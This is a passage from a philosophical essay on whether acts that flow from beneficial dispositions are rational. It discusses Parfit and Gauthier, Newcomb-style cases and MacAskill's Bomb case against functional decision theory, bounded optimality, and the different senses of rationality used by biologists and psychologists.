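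Parfit uses the island to test three versions of Gauthier's principle. In the earliest, it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. The islander reasonably believed this, so on this version he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted that conclusion at first.

He later added the requirement that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Once the islander hears the threat, he no longer has reason to believe this. Parfit replies with a case in which the disposition once saved the islander's life, perhaps because he ignored an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it has then benefited him on the whole, even if he dies today, so the second version again requires him to keep the coconut. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed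 on the beach, so the islander will soon be free if he gives way. The past benefit seems a poor reason for him to keep the coconut and die.

Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it benefits the agent. The islander can then hand over the coconut in every version of the story. But this third principle no longer supports keeping promises. Trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, someone who can break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it, as the Foole argued.

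| When it is rational to act on a disposition | The fatal threat | The same threat, after the disposition once saved his life | A promise he could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|
| He reasonably expected to benefit from acquiring it | Keep the coconut | Keep the coconut | Keep the promise |
| He has reason to think that acquiring it benefited him on the whole | Give the coconut | Keep the coconut | Keep the promise |
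| He benefits from having it now | Give the coconut | Give the coconut | Break the promise |

Gauthier might answer that a truly trustworthy person can't break her promise, and that it can't be rational to do the impossible. Parfit grants that the islander's disposition might be so strong that he can't bring himself to hand over the coconut. That might excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it wouldn't make his death rational. If nothing stops him except his own desires and dispositions, he could have done otherwise in the sense that matters here.

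A similar disagreement concerns nuclear deterrence, where the agent makes the threat that fails. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails, since nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational, but denied that the retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. The intention is meant to protect the country, and by the time anyone retaliates, it has failed. Similarly, when a useful disposition does lead to harmful acts, those acts are unwelcome side effects, like the nausea caused by a drug that is worth taking. A patient can decide to take the drug without thinking the nausea is in any way good.

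In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier gave up his earlier position on failed threats but still tried to defend promises. He argued that an agent deciding whether to carry out a plan should compare what she can expect if she does with what she could have expected if she had never adopted it. On this view, carrying out the plan is rational if it is the better of these two, even if dropping the plan now would be better still.

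A trader whose partner's goods have already arrived would get 2/3 by sending his own goods and 1 by keeping them. He should still send them, because he would have got only 1/3 if there had been no agreement. But a man whose bomb threat has failed should not set off the bomb, because he would die, and he would be alive if he had never made the threat.

Gauthier's new test supports keeping to a plan in one case involving a predictor but not in another. Someone who planned to leave the thousand dollars in the transparent boxes, and who sees the million, should leave the thousand, because without the plan she would probably have found only $1,000. But someone who planned to refuse all blackmail, and who receives a threat anyway, should pay, because refusing would cost her $1,000,000 and without the plan she would have lost only $1,000. A designer would still rather build an agent who refuses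 to the end, so on this test, the agent that the designer prefers can act irrationally.

### Whether a useful theory is true

Gauthier had also argued that people who accept his theory of rationality do better than people who accept the standard one, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. Parfit doubts this. If being trustworthy is good for someone, then making herself trustworthy has good expected results, so on the standard theory she should do it if she can. On both theories, then, she should become the same sort of person, but they differ on whether her later acts of keeping promises at a loss are rational.

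People can acquire a disposition to do what they consider irrational, as the man with the drug did. But Parfit accepts that becoming trustworthy would often be easier for someone who believed Gauthier's theory, because she could do it just by deciding to, without drugs or hypnosis. So he supposes for the sake of argument that believing the theory is in people's interests, and asks what would follow.

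Gauthier originally argued from the standard theory, which holds that it is rational to do what benefits oneself. He claimed that believing his own theory would benefit oneself, and concluded that it is rational to believe it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested an objection to this argument in a letter to Parfit. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies about which beliefs are rational. Either way, the argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

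Gauthier later dropped the premise and argued directly from the benefits of his view. Parfit thinks this confuses what he calls practical reasons with epistemic reasons, which bear on whether a belief is true. Suppose a rich eccentric offers a woman a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The money may give her a good practical reason to see a hypnotist, but it is not evidence about the shape of the earth.

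The distinction also applies to desires and intentions, and in other work Parfit gives it more general names. A state-given reason comes from the benefits of being in a state, such as believing, wanting or intending something. An object-given reason comes from facts about what one believes, wants or intends. If intending to retaliate will deter an enemy, that is a state-given reason to have the intention. The effects of the retaliation itself provide an object-given reason for or against it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays people for intending to drink a mild poison, whether or not they drink it. The payment is a state-given reason to intend to drink the poison, but not an object-given one. In these terms, Parfit objects that Gauthier starts from a state-given reason to be disposed to act in a certain way and concludes that there is a reason to perform the act.

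To infer that his theory is true because it is useful, Gauthier would need the principle that acts are rational if it is in our interests to believe they are. But he rejects that principle himself. He imagines a demon who rewards various beliefs about rationality, and he says that in the demon's world it would be rational to hold false ones. Parfit gives the example of a demon who rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. It might also benefit two people to hold contradictory beliefs about rationality, which can't both be true. If Gauthier shows only that his theory is useful to believe, he hasn't answered the Foole, because the theory may still be a useful illusion.

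A defender of Gauthier could say that belief is a poor model for action, because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits from them, while acts aim at the agent's own good. It therefore seems odd to ignore benefits when judging acts. But Parfit does count the benefits of the act itself, and leaves out only the benefits of being someone who would perform it. The parallel with belief shows that the benefits of being in a certain state don't automatically justify the beliefs or acts that the state produces, but it doesn't prove that they never justify acts.

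Parfit's argument is stronger when he answers the complaint that, on the standard theory, being rational can leave people worse off. Gauthier admits that rational belief can do this too, if somebody rewards people for reasoning badly, and he says that no theory could avoid it. Parfit points out that a theory easily could, by counting reasoning as rational whenever it benefits the reasoner, but nobody wants that theory. If rational belief can leave people worse off, it is hard to see why rational action could not.

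### Predictors who reward irrationality

Causal decision theorists had already given a similar answer about Newcomb's problem. In "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978), Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that if someone predicts people's behaviour very well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the one-boxers' money is evidence only of how the predictor hands out rewards.

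Lewis said much the same in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He argued that two-boxers end up with so little, despite being rational, because the predictor reserved the millions for the irrational. Two-boxers never had a chance to choose a million, since there was none in the box when they chose. On this view, it is unfair to compare a one-boxer in front of a full box with a two-boxer in front of an empty one.

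The transparent version, which Gibbard and Harper also discuss, makes the argument from wealth awkward for EDT. An agent who follows EDT takes both boxes there too, and usually finds only the thousand. So if a follower of EDT asks two-boxers why they aren't rich, anyone who would leave the thousand behind can ask EDT's follower the same question.

Yudkowsky accepts that a predictor could reward people for having certain genes or for being irrational in some special way, but he thinks Newcomb's problem is different. The philosopher Richard Chappell quotes him in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. Yudkowsky imagines Rachel, who takes both boxes, envying Irene, who takes one. Rachel lacks only Irene's choice, which was open to her too, and Yudkowsky thinks a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices. Chappell replies that Rachel envies Irene's disposition rather than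 her choice. She would like to have had that disposition when the predictor made the forecast, and then to take both boxes.

Chappell also imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. It would be good to fall below that level, but this wouldn't make the resulting acts reasonable. One reader drew the same distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with their alphabetical choosers: the demon, unlike Newcomb's predictor, punishes a way of thinking. The distinction is real, but it doesn't refute Gibbard and Harper, who needn't claim that the predictor dislikes any way of thinking. If one-boxing is irrational, then paying people for predictable one-boxing is paying them for irrationality, however they arrive at it. The two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational.

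### The Bomb case

MacAskill tried to break this deadlock with a case in which the useful policy has a horrible result that the agent can foresee. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), he imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100.

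A predictor, who died long ago, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and kept Left empty if she predicted Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left, and the agent can see the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and will never face another prediction.

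According to MacAskill, an agent who follows FDT takes Left. If her decision procedure outputs "Left", it also output "Left" in the simulation, so there is no bomb and she saves $100. An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays the $100 and lives.

The designer's calculation shows why FDT has this result. An agent who always takes Right loses $100. An agent who always takes Left loses her life with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴ and otherwise loses nothing. If her life is worth *L* dollars, her expected loss from taking Left is *L*/10²⁴ dollars, which is less than $100 whenever *L* is less than 10²⁶. That threshold is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output, so by any ordinary valuation the designer prefers the agent who takes Left.

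MacAskill draws on the case to support a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each option will give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most. The principle doesn't depend on any view about how to calculate expected utility, because the agent has no uncertainty. FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs. In reply to the objection that a sensible person is never completely certain, MacAskill says that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

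Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill's critique. Demski thinks that one should judge a policy by its expected utility on the probabilities the agent assigned before she saw anything. Taking Left is right by that measure. An agent who takes Left and finds a bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favour, which may still have been a good bet. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's description implies that things would almost always have gone differently for an agent who takes Left, and Demski sees no reason to ignore those other outcomes.

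MacAskill had anticipated this measure and found it odd. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tries both, and discovers that she prefers hummus. He argues that if she goes by her prior probabilities, she will order the avocado. Demski replies that this confuses policies with single choices. "Order whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility than "order avocado", even before she has tasted anything. The best policy differs from learning first and then choosing only in special cases, such as Bomb and the transparent boxes.

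This answers the sandwich example, but not Bomb. Demski shows that taking Left is part of a policy with excellent odds, which MacAskill never denied. MacAskill made the agent the last person alive so that her choice couldn't benefit her reputation or affect later predictions in her favour. The policy's benefits all lie in situations that she now knows she isn't in.

Another reader of the critique noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulation takes Left, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent pays $100 only if something has gone wrong. An FDT agent who sees a bomb would then take Right, as anyone else would. FDT has the agent take Left and burn only if the simulation also saw a bomb. People who find the case absurd may be imagining that the simulation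 saw no bomb.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a case that avoids some of these difficulties. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and she wakes only the people she expects to do it. A designer would want an agent that would cut off its leg, since that agent has a 0.999 probability of being woken, compared with 0.001 for one that would not. But after thirty years awake, the agent can gain nothing by cutting off its leg.

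Almost everyone who would cut off a leg in this case has to do it. Because the bad outcome isn't rare, Demski's gambler doesn't help defenders of FDT, who have to say that thirty years of life are worth the loss of a leg. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the agent is already awake, and no decision she makes now can change that. Some defenders reply that she might be the simulation, in which case her choice would still matter. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The defenders object that if she can tell she isn't the simulation and acts on that, the simulation will no longer predict her well.

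### How much FDT's success depends on the predictor

MacAskill also doubts that FDT would succeed as often as its defenders claim. A predictor could do better than chance without running anything like the agent's decision procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she could just ask people where they come from. An agent who followed FDT would then treat the connection between the prediction and the choice as a mere correlation and take both boxes. But the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. MacAskill reports that Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its original appeal.

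The line between a prediction and a correlation is also hard to draw. MacAskill imagines a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, that makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that another person examines the agent, sees the condition, and puts the money in. If this person counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box. We can imagine her as gradually less sophisticated, until she hardly understands what she is doing. At some point FDT's recommendation has to switch, and it is hard to believe that such a tiny change could matter so much.

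Yudkowsky and Soares say that parents should be glad if a daughter they love follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules, because nobody's brain could do the calculations for FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment.

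### Judging agents and acts separately

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have answered a question about decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. He proposes "global CDT", which applies the causal test to anything we want to assess, whether an act, a character or a set of rules. In each case, the right option is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility.

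In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting may be the right act for someone who doesn't care what happens to the other player. It may still be right for them to be a cooperative person if they will face many such dilemmas and others can tell what kind of person they are. MacAskill doesn't regard this as "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and an act that comes from it is irrational, so no single thing is both.

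CDT can therefore be self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard people would sometimes do better not to use it. In a long online exchange in 2019, a defender of FDT treated this as a serious defect, but a sceptic who leaned towards CDT did not. The sceptic compared it with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Many utilitarians think people would produce more well-being by keeping promises and being loyal to friends than by constantly calculating, and few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism. He also observed that no criterion can satisfy both of two attractive principles, that agents should never choose what will definitely make things worse and that a criterion should never recommend that agents follow a different one. He would rather give up the second.

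The sceptic distinguished what makes a decision rational from what algorithm to build into a machine. The defender replied that what makes a decision good is the same in an AI as in a brain. The defender argued that the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, and that whether a way of deciding works correctly likewise doesn't depend on whether a brain or a machine uses it.

That seems right, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. MacAskill could agree that a woman and a robot facing the bomb should both take Right, and still advise an engineer to build a robot that takes Left. He distinguishes making an agent from being one, whatever the agent is made of. The defender's better argument was that an agent who can revise its own way of deciding is making itself. When it deliberates, it decides which rule it runs, much as an engineer does. A last-minute change of mind was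 part of its rule from the start, so the predictor would have foreseen it. The sceptic could still ask which rule the agent should settle on once the bomb is in front of it.

### The charge of winning by definition

Bentham's Bulldog insists on the distinction more strongly than MacAskill does. He says decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. He grants that refusing blackmail may be a good disposition, but thinks it is sensible to pay once a threat has been made. He thinks defenders of FDT who point to its success simply assume that beneficial dispositions and rational ones are the same.

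He also doubts that success can decide between the theories, because each does best by the measure its own supporters favour. Followers of FDT do best if one counts the utility that depends on the output of their decision procedure, while followers of CDT do best if one counts the utility that their acts cause. Among people who are actually looking at MacAskill's bomb, followers of CDT are the ones who survive.

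One critic replied that if the essay settles the question by definition, there was no reason to write the rest of it. This objection has some force. If "rational" just means "best for the agent from now on", then the agent should undeniably pay $100 and avoid the bomb, but we have learned nothing about how to decide. Gauthier ran into the same difficulty from the other direction. He defended his verdict on the robbery by calling "rationality" a technical term. Parfit, who said he was using the word in its ordinary sense, answered that a stipulation would make Gauthier's view trivial.

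The charge doesn't answer the bomb and severed-leg examples, however. Someone with an ordinary idea of a sensible decision, and no theory about it, can still find it absurd to burn to death to save $100. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls recommendations of this kind "insane", according to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026). Other people find it just as absurd that rational agents should predictably end up poor. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog continues an argument, already several rounds long, with another blogger, Heighn, about whether the best kind of agent to be always acts rationally. By July 2026, *Reframing* described the debate as an impasse and noted that many people suspect the two sides are trying to do different things.

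## The view that rationality is relative to a standpoint

On the third view, things are rational or irrational only relative to a standpoint and a measure. The two sides may therefore both be right, if they are answering different questions. An engineer can call her robot rational because no other robot would have served her better, and still agree that the robot's last turn was a mistake given what it knew.

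Some researchers in artificial intelligence adopted this view because no real machine can do all the calculations that decision theory requires. Biologists and psychologists came to it after noticing that "rational" meant different things in different fields, and that an animal could be rational in one sense and not in another.

### Why a limited agent needs a designer

Tash (1994) argues in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* that rationality is a relation between an agent and an outside designer, and that neither can apply the notion to itself. He starts from standard decision theory, applied to whole plans. A plan is a tree of acts with a branch for each observation the agent might make along the way, and under the theory, the best plan is the one with the highest expected utility.

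An agent may have all the information it needs for this calculation and still be unable to do it. Tash gives the example of playing speed chess against a strong program whose specifications you know. In principle you could work out how to maximise your chance of winning, but you would run out of time long before you finished.

The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1955 that agents with limited powers should "satisfice", which means looking at only some of the possible plans and accepting one that is good enough even if things go badly. This reduces the work, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough and which plans to look at. Tash points out that this decision isn't obviously easier than the original one.

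The agent might instead reason about its own reasoning, with one part choosing acts and a controlling part deciding which calculations are worth doing first. But the controlling part can't find out which calculations are useful by trying them all, because the agent would then be doing all the work it was trying to avoid. The controlling part therefore has to ignore some of what the agent could work out, and something has to determine what it ignores.

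### Betting on products

Tash illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. An agent has to bet on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger, such as 10110 × 10011 or 11001 × 10001. In decimal, these are 22 × 19 = 418 and 25 × 17 = 425, so a guess could easily be wrong. The agent has a rough idea of the odds and of how much effort multiplying would take.

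Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct bet pays 10, an incorrect one pays nothing, and multiplying takes effort worth 2. If the agent's guess is right with probability *p*, guessing is worth 10*p* and multiplying is worth 8. The agent should guess when *p* is above 0.8 and multiply when it is below. But comparing the two options also takes effort. Suppose the agent faces many such bets, with *p* spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

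| What the agent does | Average result if comparing costs 1 | Average result if comparing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always multiplies | 8 | 8 |
| Compares, then takes the better option | 7.4 | 8.2 |

When comparing the options reduces the payoff by 1, the agent that thinks about whether to multiply does worst. It could discover this only by a further calculation, which would also reduce its payoff, and so on.

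Hacking recognised the problem but implied that the calculations become smaller at each level, until one can safely ignore them. Tash doubts this. The rule for deciding whether to multiply is more complicated to state than multiplying or guessing, even if it takes less work to apply. It is also one of many possible rules, each ignoring different parts of what the agent knows. Choosing among these rules is harder still, unless someone simplifies that choice as well. Tash concludes that someone outside the agent has to decide what it should ignore.

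A designer could do the calculations in the table once and build an agent that always multiplies. But her calculations relied on an assumption about how *p* is distributed, and the table doesn't include the time she spent on them. To judge whether she used that time well, we have to treat her as an agent and evaluate her from outside. Tash says the same about learning. A designer uses her own prior probabilities to judge how an agent responds to evidence, and only someone else, with other priors, can judge whether hers were reasonable.

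Tash treats "agent" and "designer" as roles that anyone or anything might have. An economist who models shoppers takes the designer's role towards them, and one part of a program can take it towards another. Tash uses this to answer critics of AI such as Hubert Dreyfus, who contrasted machines that follow formal rules with people who respond directly to their situation. Tash replies that any limited agent, human or machine, has to act without a full justification, and is a formal reasoner only when interpreted that way from outside.

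### The best program a machine can run

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give the designer's standard a precise form, which they call bounded optimality. They propose that designers aim for this rather than for perfect or calculative rationality. A perfectly rational agent always performs the act with the highest expected utility, which leaves no time for working out what that act is. A calculatively rational agent gets the right answer eventually, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

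Let *M* be a machine and **E** a set of environments, each with a probability *p*(*E*). The value of a program *l* is

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × U(what happens in *E* when *M* runs *l*)

and the bounded-optimal program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all the programs *l* that *M* can run.

"Argmax" picks out the program with the highest value. That value is the sum the designer uses to rank policies, and the choice is limited to programs the hardware can run. The utility function U belongs to the designer, and the program need not represent it.

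The definition can always be satisfied, because at least one of the programs a machine can run must score highest. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Most of them don't play chess, but at least one would score best against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which one, but they identify the best program in some simpler cases.

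In one example, an agent has several procedures for choosing an act, and the slower ones give better answers. If the agent knows its deadline, the best program runs only the best procedure that will finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the reward by *c*, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest expected reward minus *c* times its running time. If the deadline is unknown, a program can run several procedures in turn and act on the best answer it has when time runs out.

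Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. They calculate the value of running all three in order, and the same method gives the value of running each alone.

| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
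| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The procedure that gives the best answers is a poor choice here, because it finishes in time only three times in ten. The full sequence does no better than the 5-second procedure alone, since the last procedure in it would finish only after fourteen seconds.

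Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that sorts post. The machine has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or else reject it. It can use any of forty neural networks, of which the slower ones are more accurate. With letters arriving about six times a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. Russell and Subramanian assumed the relation between speed and accuracy, so the figure illustrates the method and isn't a measurement from a real sorting office.

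Now suppose the next letter arrives early, and the machine acts on a fast network's answer and sends a letter for Leeds to the Luton bin. The machine has made a mistake, though no program it could have run would do better over the year. Bounded optimality is a standard for programs and doesn't apply separately to the decision about the Leeds letter. Russell and Subramanian think this is right, because it is hard to see how an agent looking at only one decision could justify a less than ideal calculation, and the justification comes from the program's performance over all the decisions it will face.

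Limits on a program can also affect which behaviour is stable among several agents. If two unlimited reasoners play a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, they will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman showing that if the players are simple machines with few enough internal states compared with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

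This definition doesn't settle Newcomb's problem in favour of one-boxing, the usual answer from a designer's standpoint. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment responds only to what the agent does, and the probabilities of the environments are the same for every program, so the model can't include a predictor who examines the program before it acts. If one treats the contents of the boxes as part of the environment, the two-boxing program scores $1,000 more than the one-boxing program every time. To get one-boxing, one has to let the environment depend on the program itself.

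### Limited minds

Psychologists use the same idea to explain human judgement. In resource-rational analysis, they ask whether a mental shortcut might be the best use of a person's limited time, memory and attention. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, treats resource rationality and bounded optimality as two names for the same thing.

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. She could decide by the single most reliable cue, perhaps the distance to work, and ignore the rest. Or she could count the points in favour of each flat and take the one with more. Bhui and colleagues explain that relying on one cue works well when it is much more informative than the others, while counting works well when all the cues are about equally informative. Either method can approximate full Bayesian reasoning if the person's starting assumptions are extreme enough.

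Bhui and colleagues mention the worry that a psychologist who can choose the limits freely may be able to make almost any behaviour look optimal. An explanation based on limits is much more convincing if there is independent evidence that people have them.

The regress appears here too, since people would have to think about how much to think. Bhui and colleagues conclude that bounded optimality can only be an approximation, and that the mind must have an "inflexible core" that it doesn't work out afresh. They suggest that slower processes such as learning, cultural evolution and natural selection may support this core.

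That offers a way to end Tash's series of designers. Far enough back, the design comes from a process that didn't calculate anything, so nobody needs to ask whether it calculated well. But this explains only how the agent came to have its core. The core may still be badly suited to the agent's present surroundings, and someone has to judge that from some standpoint.

### What the agent can still ask

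Tash's argument seems to prove less than he says. It shows that no limited agent can justify everything it does, including its own justifications, but an agent might still be able to judge some of what it does. An accountant can check a firm's books without checking her own checking. Tash allows something like this when he lets one part of an agent take the designer's role towards another. This judgement relies on assumptions that the agent hasn't examined, but on his account so does any designer's judgement.

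The argument also assumes that a standard of rationality must be one that agents can apply. Someone who regards CDT as a criterion of rightness needn't accept this, and can say that the limits of people's brains affect only which decision procedure they should use. Russell and Subramanian object that a standard no program can meet doesn't help anyone build a program. That gives engineers a good reason to use a different standard, but it doesn't show that the original is false.

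A more serious difficulty is that the view seems to leave a deliberating agent without guidance. Tash says that choice is not necessarily a natural concept to apply to the agent, which just runs its algorithm, and that the demands of rationality apply to the designer's choice. This seems right for the machine that sorts post, but it is less satisfying for a woman who has received a blackmailer's letter and is wondering whether to pay. She wants reasons for paying or refusing, and she can't act on the advice to "run the best program for your brain".

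An agent could take the designer's role towards herself and ask what sort of person it would have been best to be. Her answer would be the one Yudkowsky and Soares favour, but Parfit would ask why it should decide what she does today. So treating rationality as a relation between designer and agent doesn't settle their disagreement.

### Three meanings of "rational"

The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three senses of "rationality", and Bhui and colleagues adopt his distinction. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that someone has reasoned well. Economists mean that choices, whatever process produced them, are consistent enough to describe as maximising some stable ordering of preferences. Biologists mean that behaviour maximises fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants.

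Experiments with starlings show how these can differ. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A hungry animal chooses between two options and then waits ten seconds. The informative option provides food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal at the start of the wait indicates whether food is coming. The uninformative option provides food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals don't indicate whether food is coming. The animal can't use the information, because it has to wait in either case.

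Many animals nevertheless prefer the informative option. According to *To know or not to know?* (2024), pigeons and starlings do so even when it is five times less profitable. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik let starlings choose directly between the signals, to check whether they had simply failed to learn the odds. The birds' choices showed that they knew what the signals meant. They chose the signal for certain food over the two signals for a half chance in 89 and 83 per cent of cases. They chose the signal for no food in only 4 and 6 per cent of cases.

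Vasconcelos and his colleagues think starlings value information according to how useful it would be in the wild, where a bird that learns no food is coming can look elsewhere. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a bird takes one second to find each opportunity, waits ten seconds for any food, and can leave as soon as it sees a bad signal. The informative option gives food one time in five, so the bird spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 seconds on each opportunity and gets 4 portions a minute. The uninformative option gives food half the time but always takes 11 seconds, so the bird gets about 2.7 portions a minute. If the bird has to wait after a bad signal, as in the laboratory, the informative option yields only about 1.1 portions a minute.

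If this explanation is right, the preference increases the bird's fitness in the environment where it evolved but reduces its food intake in the laboratory. An economist might still call the preference consistent by supposing that the bird values early information as well as food. It is unclear whether the bird has reasoned well, since it may not be reasoning at all. *To know or not to know?* reports that researchers still disagree about the explanation.

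Behaviour can also serve fitness without being consistent. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Berg and Gigerenzer discuss animals that sometimes try a poorer source of food to find out whether it has improved. These animals may seem to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the sampling helps them in a changing environment. Consistent behaviour can also fail to serve fitness, as when a moth flies into every candle.

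An apparent inconsistency may also come from the experiment. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that adding an inferior option could change which of the other options starlings chose, which economists would normally count as irrational. But unlike people, the birds had to learn about the options by repeatedly trying them, so birds trained with different options could end up in different physical states. Some could be hungrier than others, for example, and a hungrier bird may reasonably prefer a different option.

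Even the biological sense is ambiguous. Behaviour may increase fitness now, or it may exist because it increased fitness in the past. Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues (2022), in *More Thumbs Than Rules*, give the example of a goalkeeper who catches a ball by moving so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Predators catch prey by the same method, which is far older than football, so its usefulness to a goalkeeper is no evidence that natural selection favoured it for catching balls. It is therefore hard to infer from behaviour what an as-if designer would have designed it to do.

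### Genes and persons

The psychologist Keith Stanovich also separates the biologist's standpoint from the agent's, but he thinks people should side with the agent. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's terms "replicators" for genes and "vehicles" for the bodies that carry them. Genes copy themselves, and they become more common if their vehicles do well. People don't copy themselves in the same way, because a parent passes on only half of her genes to each child, and after five generations her genetic overlap with a descendant is only 1/32.

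In Prospect's *what drives the human*, a reviewer explains that Stanovich calls acting in the interests of one's genes "evolutionary rationality", and acting to achieve one's own goals "instrumental rationality". A gene's "interests" here are whatever would lead to more copies of it. The same act is often rational in both senses, since people have to stay alive to bring up children. Some acts are rational in only one sense, partly because few people now live as hunter-gatherers. A woman who uses contraception so that she can spend ten years sailing round the world may be doing very well by her own goals, though she leaves fewer copies of her genes.

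Stanovich wants people to understand how they came to exist and then define goals of their own. This is attractive when the designer is natural selection, because nobody has a reason to do something just because it would spread a gene. It is less obvious that an agent should ignore a designer with real aims, such as a parent. Natural selection also influenced what people want, including their love for their children, so we can't put the person first just by rejecting every desire with an evolutionary origin. We need some other way to tell which desires are the person's own, perhaps by asking which ones she would still endorse after thinking about them.

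### Whether the dispute is about a word

Bhui and colleagues list several further distinctions alongside Kacelnik's.

| Distinction | One meaning | The other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive or procedural | The agent achieves its goals within its constraints | The agent deliberates appropriately |
| Epistemic or instrumental | The agent's beliefs are accurate | The agent makes good decisions |
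| Coherence or correspondence | Judgements are consistent with logic and probability | Judgements match the facts |

They don't try to decide which sense is correct, and they note that the senses can be compatible. For instance, some false beliefs may help people perform better.

If "rational" has so many meanings, the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit might be merely verbal. Gauthier would be using the word for acts that come from a beneficial disposition, and Parfit for acts that the agent has most reason to do. We can check by dropping the word and seeing whether they still disagree. In the case of the starlings, this test leaves very little to dispute. Calling the birds' choices "rational" adds nothing once we know what they chose, what they had learned and how their choices would work out in the wild.

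Suppose, by contrast, we tell Parfit's islander that his disposition to ignore threats was the best one to acquire, and that handing over the coconut is now the only way to survive. He can accept both statements and still wonder whether to hand it over. It doesn't help to tell him that keeping the coconut is rational in one sense and giving it up is rational in another, because he can't do both. Parfit and the early Gauthier would give him different advice.

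Someone who thinks rationality is relative to a standpoint could reply that there is no further fact about what the islander should do. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about reasons, and distinguishing the senses of a word doesn't establish it.

### Whether each standpoint can have its own theory

José Luis Bermúdez argues that giving each standpoint its own version of decision theory can't work. He thinks that the theory's three jobs (guiding agents, assessing them, and explaining or predicting what they do) can't be separated, but that no version can do even two of them.

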